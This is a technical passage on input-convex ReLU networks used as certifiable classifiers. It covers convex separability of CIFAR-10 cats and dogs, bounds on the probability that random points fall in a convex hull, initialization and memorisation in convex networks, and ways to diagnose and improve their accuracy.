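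max(L₁, L₂, L₃) = L₃ + ReLU(L₂ − L₃ + ReLU(L₁ − L₂)).

The linear functions enter through the first layer and the passthrough connections, which can have negative weights, and the only weight on a hidden unit is 1.

Pfrommer and colleagues extended this result to classification. For any input-convex classifier and any closed, bounded convex region of inputs, some ReLU ICNN gives the same labels across the region, except on a set of arbitrarily small volume. The exception is necessary because a ReLU network's class 2 region has flat sides. If the true region is a disc, the network can only approximate it with a polygon. A regular 12-sided polygon drawn around the disc has 2.3% more area than the disc, and a 100-sided one has 0.03% more.

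The proof uses a sequence of networks whose scores lie below the true score g and rise towards it. Class 2 inputs have true scores of zero or less, so every network in the sequence classifies them correctly. The true score of a class 1 input is positive, so the networks' scores for it eventually become positive too. The set of mislabelled inputs therefore keeps shrinking, and no input stays in it forever. Approaching g from above could fail badly. If g is the distance to the class 2 region, it is zero throughout that region, so a network with even slightly higher scores would put the whole region in class 1.

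The proof also shows that the probability of an error shrinks to zero for inputs drawn from any fixed distribution on the region, because every input is eventually classified correctly. This is more useful for images than the theorem's statement about volume, since photographs might occupy such a tiny part of pixel space that a small volume of errors could include all of them. The remaining errors are all class 1 inputs labelled as class 2, which in a malware detector means missed malware.

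Each class 1 example in a finite training set becomes correctly classified at some point in the same sequence, and since there are finitely many of them, some network in the sequence classifies them all correctly. An input-convex ReLU network can therefore label any convexly separable training set without error.

### Rebuilding cats from dogs

To test whether the CIFAR-10 cats and dogs meet this condition, Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each cat picture as a weighted average of all 5,000 dog pictures, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. They looked for the weights that minimize the ℓ2 distance to the cat picture, which a standard solver can find because the problem is convex. They then did the same for each dog picture, using the 5,000 cat pictures.

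The reconstructions were poor. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the ℓ1 error was at least 52, an average of about 4 of the 255 brightness steps for each of the 3,072 values. In a typical case, the ℓ1 error was 295, or about 24 steps per value, and the ℓ2 error was 6.65. The training set is therefore convexly separable in both orders.

The smallest error, 52, also gives a margin in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norm of a change is at most √3,072 times its ℓ2 norm, so every cat is at least 52/√3,072, or about 0.94, from the dogs' convex hull. That distance is far too large to be a rounding error in the solver.

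### A network that fits every training image

The reconstructions also provide the weights of a network with perfect training accuracy. Let xᵢ be a cat, let pᵢ be the point of the dogs' hull nearest to it, and let aᵢ = xᵢ − pᵢ. With one hidden unit per cat, the score is

g(x) = ReLU(a₁·(x − p₁)) + … + ReLU(a₅₀₀₀·(x − p₅₀₀₀)) − ε,

where ε is a small positive number. All the output weights are 1, and any negative weights are in the first layer, so this is an ICNN.

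To check the dogs, take any point y in their hull. Moving from pᵢ a fraction t of the way towards y stays inside the hull and changes the squared distance to xᵢ to

‖aᵢ‖² − 2t·aᵢ·(y − pᵢ) + t²·‖y − pᵢ‖².

If aᵢ·(y − pᵢ) were positive, a small enough t would make this less than ‖aᵢ‖², which is impossible because no point of the hull is closer to xᵢ than pᵢ. So aᵢ·(y − pᵢ) is at most zero. Every hidden unit is therefore zero at every dog, so every dog scores −ε.

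At the cat xᵢ, unit i equals aᵢ·aᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖², and the other units can't be negative. Since each cat is at least 0.94 from the hull, ‖aᵢ‖² is at least 0.88. Any ε between 0 and 0.88 therefore gives every cat a positive score.

A small example shows the construction at work. Suppose the dogs are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose hull is a triangle, and the cats are (2, 2), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The nearest hull points to the cats are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so with ε = 0.5 the score is

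g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) − 0.5.

| Example | Class | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Dog | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| (2, 0) | Dog | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 2) | Dog | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| (2, 2) | Cat | 2, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 1) | Cat | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | Cat | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 |

No straight line separates these classes, because the dog at (0, 0) is halfway between two of the cats.

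An and colleagues had already proved in 2017 that a network with one hidden layer, and one unit for each excluded point, can separate two finite sets exactly when they are convexly separable. Their proof works with any plane that divides an excluded point from the other set's hull. The nearest points determine specific planes, which Pfrommer and colleagues' solver had in effect already computed. A solver's answer is slightly inexact, but this can be corrected by replacing aᵢ·pᵢ in each unit with the largest value of aᵢ·y over the 5,000 dogs. The unit is then zero on all of them, apart from rounding in the last digits, which ε allows for.

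In Open Problem 3.9, Pfrommer and colleagues ask researchers to "learn" an input-convex ReLU network that fits all these images. Whether the construction solves the problem depends on what counts as learning. The network's weights come entirely from the training data, by solving 5,000 convex optimisation problems. But Pfrommer and colleagues wanted better design and optimisation of these classifiers, and the construction does not improve gradient descent.

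It does show that the target exists within a simple architecture, one without depth or passthrough connections. Multiplying the network's score by a large enough constant brings the cross-entropy loss as close to zero as desired, so the training loss also favours networks like this one. However, the first layer has 15.4 million weights, about 400 times as many as the whole convolutional network that Pfrommer and colleagues trained to tell cats from dogs. Some units may be unnecessary, because a plane that cuts off one cat may also cut off others.

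Reproducing the dogs' entire hull would be much harder than separating 5,000 cats from it, because the number of faces of a hull can grow exponentially with the dimension. Balestriero, Wang and Baraniuk showed in *DeepHull* that a large enough ICNN can match a dataset's hull exactly. They also trained ICNNs to approximate the hulls of 100,000 random points. In three dimensions, about 92% of the learned region was inside the true hull, and it covered about 92% of that hull. In seven dimensions, both figures fell to 78%.

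### Random points and a weak bound

Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that the cats and dogs are separable because images have so many dimensions. In support, they proved a theorem about random data. Suppose class 1 has M points and class 2 has N, and every coordinate of every point is an independent random number between −1 and 1. The probability that the classes are convexly separable is at least

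1 − (1 − M!N!/(M + N)!)^d,

and it is 1 if the number of dimensions d is at least M + N.

The formula counts only one way to separate the classes, in which every class 1 point has a lower value than every class 2 point on at least one coordinate. With three points per class, there are 20 equally likely ways to arrange the class labels along a coordinate, and one of them separates the classes this way. In 10 dimensions, the bound is therefore 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With ten points per class, only one arrangement in 184,756 does so, and the bound is 1.6% even in 3,072 dimensions.

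In both cases there are more dimensions than points, so the other part of the theorem already guarantees separation. The proof finds a flat boundary by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per point and one unknown per dimension. The formula is needed only when d is less than M + N, and it is very weak in that range. For two classes of equal size, with at least two points each, it never exceeds 42%.

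CIFAR-10 falls into this range, with 10,000 training images of cats and dogs in 3,072 dimensions. The bound is about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁵, which is so small that it is almost uninformative. The Malimg malware task falls outside this range. It used at most 5,898 files of 262,144 bytes each, so if the files behaved like random points, a flat boundary could separate them under any labelling.

### Sharper results on convex hulls

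Convex separation fails only if some class 1 point lies in the convex hull of the class 2 points. In 1963, Wendel proved a formula for the probability that the convex hull of n random points in d dimensions misses the origin. The formula holds when the points are independent, in general position, and drawn from a distribution that is symmetric about the origin. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) gives this probability as the chance of at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021) build on Wendel's formula in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*.

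By symmetry, each point is as likely as its mirror image through the origin, so one can fix n points and toss a coin for the sign of each. The hull misses the origin when some plane through the origin has all the signed points on one side. The number of sign patterns that allow this is the same for any n points in general position, so *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) counts the patterns for a convenient choice, points of the form (1, s, s², …, s^(d−1)) with increasing values of s.

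For these points, a plane through the origin corresponds to a polynomial in s of degree at most d − 1, which changes sign at most d − 1 times. Such a plane can therefore produce a pattern exactly when the pattern's signs, read in order, change at most d − 1 times. In a random pattern of n signs, each of the n − 1 pairs of neighboring signs differs with probability one half.

Wagner and Welzl proved in 2001 that, for random points from any distribution with a density, the probability that their hull contains a given point is at most the value Wendel's formula gives for the origin. We can apply this by treating the cats as given points and the 5,000 dogs as random ones. The chance that the dogs' hull contains a particular cat is then at most the chance of 3,072 or more heads in 4,999 coin tosses. The expected number of heads is about 2,500 with a standard deviation of 35, so 3,072 is 16 standard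 deviations above the mean, and the probability is below 10⁻⁵⁷. The chance that the hull contains at least one of the 5,000 cats is therefore below 10⁻⁵³.

The table below compares the two parts of Pfrommer and colleagues' theorem with this hull bound. If there are no more class 2 points than dimensions, their hull has no volume, so a random class 1 point falls outside it with probability 1.

| Points per class | Dimensions | One-coordinate formula | More dimensions than points | Hull bound |
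|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 3,072 | 1.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 19 | 0.01% | – | 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.004% | – | 80% |
| 5,000 | 3,072 | about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁵ | – | above 1 − 10⁻⁵³ |

Real images don't meet the assumptions exactly, because pixels take only 256 values and so their distribution has no density. This may matter little, since *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that the correction to Wendel's formula is exponentially small for some discrete distributions.

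Neighbouring pixels also tend to be similar, so most of the variation between photographs lies in far fewer than 3,072 directions. The hull bound counts every direction in which the dogs vary, however slightly, and does not measure distance. It would hold even if every cat lay only just outside the dogs' hull. The margin of 0.94 that Pfrommer and colleagues' reconstructions imply therefore adds information about distance that the bound does not provide.

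The separation itself is much less informative, because the bound does not depend on the pictures being of cats and dogs. If someone took 10,000 pictures of dogs and labelled half of them "cat" at random, the two groups would very probably be convexly separable too. Passing the hull test on a training set of this size mainly shows that the set has few pictures relative to the number of dimensions.

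### Test images outside the hull

Wendel's formula gives the chance that a hull covers the centre of a distribution, which is the easiest point to cover. That chance reaches one half with 2d random points, or 6,144 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. Covering a typical new point takes vastly more. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a 1988 result by Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a ball. As d grows, the hull of N points almost certainly contains a new point if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly misses it if N is below. This threshold is about 50,000 in 42 dimensions, the size of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and about 10⁴⁵⁹ in 3,072 dimensions.

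Experiments on photographs give the same result, even though photographs are not spread evenly through a ball. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training images. The farthest was about 13.7 from the hull in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, while two training images are 19 apart on average. Images with shuffled pixels and random images were much farther from the hull, so real test images are at least related to the training set.

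Balestriero and colleagues kept only part of each image, up to 147 values, and measured how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training set. The share dropped exponentially as they kept more values, and was negligible at far fewer values than a full image has. A test image outside the hull on a small patch is also outside it on the whole image, because discarding values can never move a point out of a hull.

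These findings mean that a convex classifier can fit the training set perfectly and still do no better than guessing on the test set. Consider a classifier whose class 2 region is the convex hull of the 5,000 training dogs, with the distance to that hull as its score. It labels every training image correctly and gives every training cat a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 0.94. But every test dog lies outside the hull of all the training images, and therefore outside the smaller hull of the dogs, so the classifier labels every test dog as a cat. It also labels every test cat as a cat, so its test accuracy is 50%.

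The network with one unit per cat is slightly less strict, because its region is larger than the hull. A counting argument suggests how it would treat new dogs. For 5,001 dogs, the point of their hull nearest to a given cat is a weighted average of some number s of the dogs. If we set one dog aside at random and build the cat's hidden unit from the remaining 5,000, the unit responds to the missing dog only if that dog was one of the s, which has probability s/5,001.

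In one of Yousefzadeh's examples, the nearest hull point to a test image was an average of 26 training images. If the cats are similar to this example, each unit would respond to about 0.5% of new dogs. With 5,000 units, a new dog would activate 26 of them on average, and a few strong responses are enough for the network to mislabel it. This argument does not give an error rate, because the responses might be concentrated on a minority of unusual dogs, but it gives little reason to expect the network to generalise.

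It could help to also classify images as dogs if they are within some distance of the dogs' hull. The dog region would still be convex, and new dogs may tend to be closer to the hull than new cats are. Yousefzadeh cites an encouraging result from MNIST handwritten digits, where the distances from a test image to the hulls of the ten classes, in a reduced space of 100 dimensions, were enough to predict the label of more than 98.5% of test images. However, that method compares several distances, and the difference between two convex distance functions is generally not convex. The result is also weak evidence about cats and dogs, which are much harder to tell apart than digits.

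*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objects that images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, since they lie on a lower-dimensional curved surface, or manifold. Balestriero and colleagues had tested a version of this idea. When they placed data on a one-dimensional curve that wound through many dimensions, the number of points needed to cover new ones still grew exponentially. It stopped growing only when the data lay in a flat space of fixed dimension. For convex classifiers, the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the data matters rather than the manifold's dimension, because the average of two points on a curved surface usually lies off the surface.

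Yousefzadeh found that every CIFAR-10 test image also lies outside the training hull in learned features, using the last 64 features of a network trained on that dataset. *Deep Learning Generalization, Extrapolation, and Over-parameterization* (2022) repeats the result. Ordinary networks still classify these images well, so being outside the hull does not prevent generalisation. Generalisation depends on how the decision regions extend beyond the training data, and an input-convex classifier can extend its class 2 region only in ways that keep it convex.

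### What the underlying classes would need

Perfect accuracy on all possible pictures would require a convex region that contains every dog and no cat. We can't tell from the 5,000 training dogs whether such a region exists, because their convex hull keeps growing as more dogs are added. How soon the hull reaches a particular cat depends on the cat's Tukey depth, which is the smallest share of all dogs on one side of a plane through the cat. The depth is zero if a plane separates the cat from every dog, and one half if the cat is at the center of a symmetric distribution of dogs.

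Hayakawa and colleagues proved that, in d dimensions, the convex hull of 3d/α random points almost certainly contains a given point of depth α when d is large. In 3,072 dimensions, a cat image with depth 1% among dog images would therefore almost certainly be inside the hull of about 920,000 dogs. No input-convex classifier could label that cat and all those dogs correctly, even though there might be no conflict in a training set of 5,000 dogs. Faint, low-contrast cats are perhaps the most likely to have positive depth, because they are close to the grey blur from averaging many dogs.

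Depth also limits classifiers that make some errors. Suppose an input-convex classifier mislabels a share β of all dogs. Every cat it labels correctly lies outside the convex region it labels as dog, so some plane separates the cat from that region. Any dogs on the cat's side of the plane are mislabelled, so the cat's depth is at most β. For 90% accuracy on both classes, at least 90% of cats would need a depth of 10% or less.

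That condition alone is probably easy to meet, since each cat can have its own plane and there are 3,072 dimensions in which to find one. It is harder to keep all the planes together from cutting off more than 10% of dogs. A classifier generalises when a limited set of planes removes most cats and few dogs, including those outside the training set. We can measure this for any particular classifier with held-out images, but not with the hull test.

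### Flips and crops

Training usually adds altered copies of each image so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant changes. In their main experiments on cats and dogs, Pfrommer and colleagues padded each picture by three pixels on every side, cropped it back to its original size at a random position and sometimes flipped it horizontally. The 49 possible positions and two orientations give up to 98 versions of each picture, so the 5,000 dog pictures become as many as 490,000.

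The convex region must then contain all these versions and their averages. The average of a dog image and its mirror image is a symmetrical image with two faint heads, and the average of the dog's 49 positions is a blurred dog. An input-convex classifier that fits the augmented data must label all such images as dogs, although none of them appears in the data, and still exclude every version of every cat.

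Pfrommer and colleagues ran their hull test only on unaugmented images, so their separability result covers only those. Wendel's formula does not guarantee separability for the augmented set, because 490,000 dog images is far more than 6,144, and versions of the same picture are not independent. The cats may well remain outside the dogs' hull, since covering typical points takes many more images than covering the centre. Settling this would take a larger version of the same test. The set of dogs contains every mirror image, so a cat and its mirror image are equally far from the hull, and testing one orientation is enough. That leaves 245,000 cat images to compare with the hull of 490,000 dog images.

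## Why trained convex classifiers fall short of their capacity

Some input-convex network can label every cat and dog in the CIFAR-10 training set correctly, but the networks that Pfrommer and colleagues trained came nowhere near that. These are their results without a feature map, cropping or flipping:

| Sensitive class | Training accuracy | Balanced test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 73.4% | 57.3% |
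| Dogs | 77.2% | 63.9% |

With cats as the sensitive class, the network reached 73.4% accuracy on the training images and roughly 57% on new images, where guessing would give 50%. The errors on the training images and the further drop on new ones can have different causes, so a better optimiser might fit the training images perfectly without improving test accuracy.

The convolutional network that Pfrommer and colleagues trained may fall short partly because it is too small, which has nothing to do with convexity. The explicit construction that fits every training image, with one hidden unit per cat, has about 400 times as many weights.

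Training an unconstrained version of the convex network, with the same layers, data and training schedule but without weight clipping, would help to separate these causes. Pfrommer and colleagues varied the Jacobian penalty, the feature map and the augmentation in their ablations, but not the clipping. When a convex classifier is less accurate than hoped, a good first test is to compare it with the unconstrained version, setting the Jacobian penalty to zero in both networks. If the unconstrained network is no more accurate, the convexity constraint probably isn't the cause. If it fits the training set and the convex network doesn't, the constraint is making training harder, ruling out functions needed to fit the data, or both.

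### Poor signal flow at the start of training

A hidden unit adds a bias to a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. After the first layer of an ICNN with ReLU activations, no term of that sum is negative, so the terms can't cancel as they do in an ordinary network. If the biases start at zero and there are no passthrough connections, then at the start of training the sum is never negative from the second hidden layer on. The ReLUs in those layers return it unchanged, so the extra layers add no new bends to the score.

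Nonnegative weights also make the units in a layer resemble each other, because they all add up the same activations with the same sign. Suppose the incoming activations are independent and equally variable, and the weights have mean μ and variance σ². Across inputs, two units in the next layer then have a correlation of about

μ² / (μ² + σ²).

The initial correlation between units is zero for ordinary weights, whose mean is zero. For weights drawn uniformly between 0 and some upper limit, it is 3/4, whatever the limit. Smaller initial weights therefore stop the activations from growing but don't make the units more varied. The correlation also increases with depth. In a further layer fed by 200 such units, it exceeds 0.99, so the units are nearly identical and training does little to differentiate them.

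Hoedt and Klambauer chose the initial weights and biases to counter both effects. Their negative initial bias brings the average sum back to zero, so units switch on for some inputs and off for others. They then solved for the weight mean and variance that would keep the variance of the sums constant from layer to layer and the correlation between units at 1/2. A correlation of zero is impossible unless the mean weight is zero. For a wide layer with N inputs, their formulas give approximately

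- a mean weight of 1.85/N
- a weight variance of 1/N
- a bias of −0.74.

With 200 inputs, the weights have a mean of about 0.009 and a standard deviation of 0.071. Since the weights are nonnegative, their standard deviation can be almost eight times their mean only if most are tiny and a few are large. Hoedt and Klambauer draw them from a log-normal distribution, by taking the exponential of samples from a normal distribution. Half the weights are below 0.0012, and about three of a unit's 200 weights exceed 0.1. Each unit therefore depends mainly on a few inputs, which differ from unit to unit. Under the formula above, two such units with independent inputs have a correlation of only 0.02.

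The benefit of the new initialization is clearest in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, Hoedt and Klambauer trained fully connected networks with five hidden layers, each as wide as the input. Convex networks with standard initialization stopped improving at a higher training loss than a nonconvex network, while those with the new initialization closely matched the nonconvex network's progress. Changing only the biases made training faster at first, but the loss levelled off where it had with standard initialization. The correlation between units therefore matters too, and centring the sums is not enough.

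The benefit nearly vanished when Hoedt and Klambauer tuned the architecture and learning rate for each method. These are the best CIFAR-10 accuracies from that search:

| Network | Best architecture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconvex | Hidden layers of 10,000 and 1,000 units | 55.9% |
| Convex, new initialization | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 55.6% |
| Convex, standard initialization | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 54.7% |
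| Convex, standard initialization and passthrough connections | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 52.5% |

All the convex networks did best with a single hidden layer. In such a network, only the weights leading to the output are constrained, so a better initialization can improve little.

Hoedt and Klambauer also tested their method on Tox21, a collection of molecules with yes-or-no labels for twelve toxic effects. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and took 512 numbers describing each molecule as input. They were evaluated by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic molecule scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The paper reports an average AUC of 80.6% with the new initialization, 78.3% with the standard one and 78.3% with passthrough connections. These averages appear to be medians over the tasks. The mean of the twelve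 published results is 81.6% for the new initialization and 80.4% for the standard one, a gain of 1.2 points rather than 2.3. The new initialization did better than the standard one on ten of the twelve tasks.

The Tox21 result is more informative about certifiable classifiers than the CIFAR-10 result. Each Tox21 task has its own convex score and threshold, so the simple certificate applies. It does not apply to the CIFAR-10 networks, which compared ten convex scores.

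The question is open for convolutional networks. Hoedt and Klambauer extended their formulas to convolutions but did not get good results, and they suspect the correlations are more complicated there. A filter's patches overlap at neighbouring positions, so activations are correlated within a channel as well as between channels.

It is also uncertain whether poor signal flow affected the cats-and-dogs network. Batch normalization recentres each channel, which corrects the shift in the mean. The residual links pass each channel on with a weight of 1, while the 144 new weights entering each unit of a later convolution average 0.0025 and sum to only about 0.36. Both features should keep the channels more distinct at the start than in a plain ICNN.

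You can check the initialization in a few minutes by passing a few hundred images through the network before training and recording each unit's sum before the ReLU. For each layer, these sums give the share of units that are positive for some images and negative for others, and the average correlation between pairs of units. If most units never change sign or the correlations are above about 0.9, the initialization is worth changing. The check is worth repeating in the deepest layers, because the correlation of 1/2 that Hoedt and Klambauer target is unstable in layers wider than about 17 units, and the actual correlation drifts towards 1 with depth.

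### Resistance to memorising

Modern networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data. Convex networks tend to stop earlier. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 architectures with convex versions of the same designs, using one convex score per class:

| Architecture | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Convex, training | Convex, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
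| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 99.2% | 63.8% | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| All-convolutional network | 99.3% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 90.6% |
| DenseNet | 99.5% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 91.1% |

The convex perceptron fitted the training data far less closely than the unconstrained one but was 6 points more accurate on new images. The convolutional networks overfitted less, and the constraint lowered their test accuracy by 2 to 3 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it lowered the DenseNet's accuracy by almost 7 points, from 75.4% to 68.5%.

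Sivaprasad and colleagues also randomised 40% of the training labels. The ordinary convolutional network eventually fitted 98.0% of the noisy labels, and its test accuracy fell to 61.8%. The convex version fitted 54.6% and finished at 81.0% on the test set. Stopping training early would have protected the ordinary network nearly as well, since its test accuracy peaked at 80.5%, against 81.6% for the convex one.

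Convexity alone doesn't explain this resistance to overfitting, since some networks with nonnegative weights still overfit. Test accuracy was 19 points below training accuracy for Sivaprasad and colleagues' convex ReLU perceptron, 10 points below when it had passthrough connections, and about 16 points below for the cats-and-dogs network.

Theory doesn't explain the shortfall either. Sivaprasad and colleagues cite an upper bound on the VC dimension (the largest number of points a type of classifier can label in every possible way) for classifiers that enclose one class with m flat boundaries in d dimensions. The bound is 2(d + 1)m log(3m). For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, it exceeds 20,000 even with two boundaries. That is more than the number of cat and dog training images, so the bound doesn't rule out memorising all of them.

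A large enough convex network could probably memorise random labels too. Yousefzadeh's finding that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training set suggests that most training images also lie outside the hull of the others. Each such image could have a hidden unit that is active only for it, whatever its label. If so, the convex perceptron fails to learn random labels because of its size or training, not because it is convex.

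Hoedt and Klambauer trained convex networks directly and did not see the same benefit for generalisation. In their tuned comparison, the best convex network was slightly less accurate than the nonconvex one. They took each network from its best epoch on validation data, which limited how much overfitting could lower the nonconvex result. That may explain part of the disagreement, although Sivaprasad and colleagues also describe using validation accuracy to decide when to stop. Hoedt and Klambauer suggest that poor initialization caused the slow progress in Sivaprasad and colleagues' training curves. If so, the convex networks could have resisted memorising partly because they trained slowly, which helps when labels are noisy or the ordinary network overfits.

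A memorisation test can distinguish slow training from a real limit on what the classifier can fit. The test trains the classifier on 200 training images with random labels, without augmentation or a Jacobian penalty. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 200 images under any labelling, and a perceptron with passthrough connections can compute any linear score. If such a perceptron can't reach 100% training accuracy, the fault is in the optimisation or the code. If it can, the next step is to repeat the test with more images and with wider layers. The result is harder to interpret for a convolutional network, which may not be able to represent the boundary because it uses the same filters at every position.

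### Convex functions that an ICNN represents poorly

Nonnegative weights guarantee convexity, but a network can be convex without them. Requiring them may therefore exclude some useful convex functions that a network of the same size could otherwise represent.

Gagneux, Massias and colleagues proved in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) that an ICNN with one hidden layer can compute any convex function that an unconstrained ReLU network of the same depth and width can. Each hidden unit bends the score along one flat boundary, upward if its output weight is positive and downward if it is negative. A downward bend makes the score nonconvex unless another unit bends it upward along the same boundary, in which case one can merge the two units.

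With two hidden layers it does exclude some functions. Gagneux and colleagues give this example, where u₁ = ReLU(x₁) and u₂ = ReLU(x₂):

f(x) = ReLU(−u₁ + u₂ − 1) + ReLU(2u₁ + u₂ − 0.5).

The weight of −1 on u₁ breaks the ICNN rule, and the first term is not convex. With x₂ = 3, it equals 2 at x₁ = −2, 2 at x₁ = 0 and 0 at x₁ = 2, so its midpoint value is above the average at the two ends, which is 1. But the first term is positive only when u₂ > 1 + u₁, and then the second term is also positive. The second term's weight of 2 on u₁ outweighs the −1, so the sum is convex. Gagneux and colleagues proved that no ICNN with two hidden layers of two units can compute this function.

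They also found an exact test for convexity, which applies under a mild condition on how the units switch. The test computes a sum for each hidden unit at every input where that unit alone is about to switch on. The sum covers every path from the unit to the output through active units, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The network is convex exactly when none of these sums is negative. In the example, the sum for u₁ is 0, 2 or 1, depending on which of the later units are active. An ICNN satisfies the test in the most restrictive way, by making every weight in every product nonnegative.

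A certificate requires only a convex score, so the tangent-plane formula would apply to a network that passed this test, despite its negative weights. But the test has to cover every combination of active units that occurs along the switching boundaries, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of units. Gagneux and colleagues experimented with random networks that had two inputs and at most seven units per layer, far fewer than an image classifier has.

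In *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs*, Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) proved that the sign constraint forces an ICNN to use n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly, even with passthrough connections. An ICNN with five hidden layers can therefore compute the exact maximum of six numbers but not seven. They cite a 2026 proof that an unrestricted ReLU network needs only two hidden layers for the maximum of n numbers. They also proved that for every k, some unrestricted network with two hidden layers and size of order k² computes a function that no ICNN with k hidden layers can compute.

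These theorems concern representing a function exactly on all possible inputs. A classifier needs only the right sign on realistic inputs, so a shallow ICNN might get close enough. Insufficient depth also can't explain why the cats-and-dogs network failed to fit its training set, since the explicit construction fits that set with one hidden layer. Still, the theorems give a reason to try max-pooling, or units that output the largest of several weighted sums. These compute a maximum in one step and preserve convexity if the weights entering them from hidden layers are nonnegative.

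Bakaev and colleagues have a stronger negative result for networks with no negative weights, which are guaranteed to be both convex and monotonic. These networks can't approximate the maximum of two numbers on the unit square, however large they are, because raising one input can never reduce their slope with respect to the other. At (0.5, 0.2), the maximum has slope 1 in the first input, but raising the second input to 0.8 reduces that slope to 0. A detector of this kind therefore can't accurately score a file by the more suspicious of two signals unless an earlier step computes that maximum as a feature.

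One way to test whether size is the limit in practice is to double the width, then add layers, and record training accuracy each time. A steady rise suggests that the network was too small. If training accuracy stays flat while the same network without the convexity constraint fits the data, more units are unlikely to help.

### When one convex region does not fit

Better training can't help if no convex region contains most of class 2 and excludes most of class 1. Passing the hull test doesn't rule this out, since the same images with random labels would probably pass it too. The drop in accuracy from 73.4% on training images to 57.3% on test images fits this explanation, but ordinary overfitting could also cause it.

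An experiment by Sivaprasad and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two, animals (six classes) and objects (four), and trained perceptrons with a single convex score, the same form as a certifiable classifier. An ordinary network reached 89.6% on test images, about 10 points below its training accuracy. A single convex network had almost no such gap, but its test accuracy was lower. They then added more convex networks, or experts, with a gating network to weight them for each image. Each added expert raised test accuracy closer to the ordinary network's, while adding experts to an ordinary network brought no improvement.

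That pattern would be expected if a single convex region is too simple for the task but several together are not. However, the gate also takes the image as input, so it can do some of the classifying. Even if one expert always output "animal" and another always output "object", the gate could separate the classes by choosing between them. A useful control would be to replace the trained experts with constant ones and measure how much accuracy remains.

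A cleaner test is to give the convex network a second convex output and predict the class with the higher score. This removes the simple certificate but leaves the rest of the network almost unchanged, including the sign constraints, initialization and depth. If training and test accuracy both rise sharply, the single convex region was the main limit. If neither changes, the limit is more likely to be the training or the network's size.

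Another test avoids gradient descent and scores each validation image by its distance to the convex hull of the class 2 training images. This distance is a convex function of the image, so the accuracy at the best threshold shows what at least one input-convex classifier can achieve on new data. If this accuracy is higher than the trained network's, training has missed a better convex region. A poor result is weaker evidence, since another convex score might still do well. Computing each distance requires solving one convex optimisation problem, so a few hundred images from each class are a reasonable sample.

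Training on a quarter, a half and all of the data also helps show whether the shortfall comes from too few examples or from the convexity constraint. If there are too few examples, adding more usually raises test accuracy. If a convex region fits the population poorly, training accuracy falls as the data grow, because more examples conflict with each other, and test accuracy levels off well below that of the unconstrained twin.

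A final check is to swap the sensitive class. A large difference in accuracy, like the one between certifying cats and certifying dogs, suggests that the data suit only one choice of sensitive class. The threat determines that choice, so the usual remedy is a feature map.

### Remedies and the certificate

Some changes that improve accuracy leave the certificate intact, and others invalidate it without any visible error.

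The log-normal initial weights and negative initial biases change only where training starts, so they don't affect the certificate. An ICNN's biases can have any sign, so Hoedt and Klambauer could also try random initial biases, which allowed a seven-layer ICNN to train on MNIST.

The ELU activation function is convex and nondecreasing if its scale is at most 1, so the closed formula still applies. The exact radius is harder to compute because ELU is curved, which turns the linear program used for ReLU networks into a more general convex program. Sivaprasad and colleagues found that ELU had a large advantage over ReLU. This may come mostly from the difficulty of training several ReLU layers, since Hoedt and Klambauer got 54.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a shallower convex ReLU network and standard initialization.

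**Whitening** rescales and mixes the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It is linear apart from a shift, so the score stays convex in the raw input and the certificate still holds. The backward pass should continue through the whitening step to the raw input. Treating whitening as a feature map also gives a valid radius, but often a much smaller one. Suppose whitening leaves one coordinate unchanged and multiplies another by 100, and an input has a score of 3 and a slope of (1, 0) in the whitened coordinates. The slope in the raw input is also (1, 0), so the ℓ2 radius is 3. The feature-map formula would divide this by whitening's Lipschitz constant of 100 and give 0.03.

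Whitening can still reduce the true robustness, because it magnifies directions in which the data hardly vary, and a network that relies on them has a steep slope with respect to the raw input. The Jacobian penalty should therefore measure the slope with respect to the raw input too. Whitening also doesn't always improve accuracy. Hoedt and Klambauer included two kinds of whitening in their search, and all their convex networks did best on CIFAR-10 without it.

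Widening the first layer makes a convex network more flexible and keeps it convex. Sivaprasad and colleagues recommend it, but in Hoedt and Klambauer's hyperparameter search, convex networks on CIFAR-10 did better with 1,000 hidden units than with 10,000.

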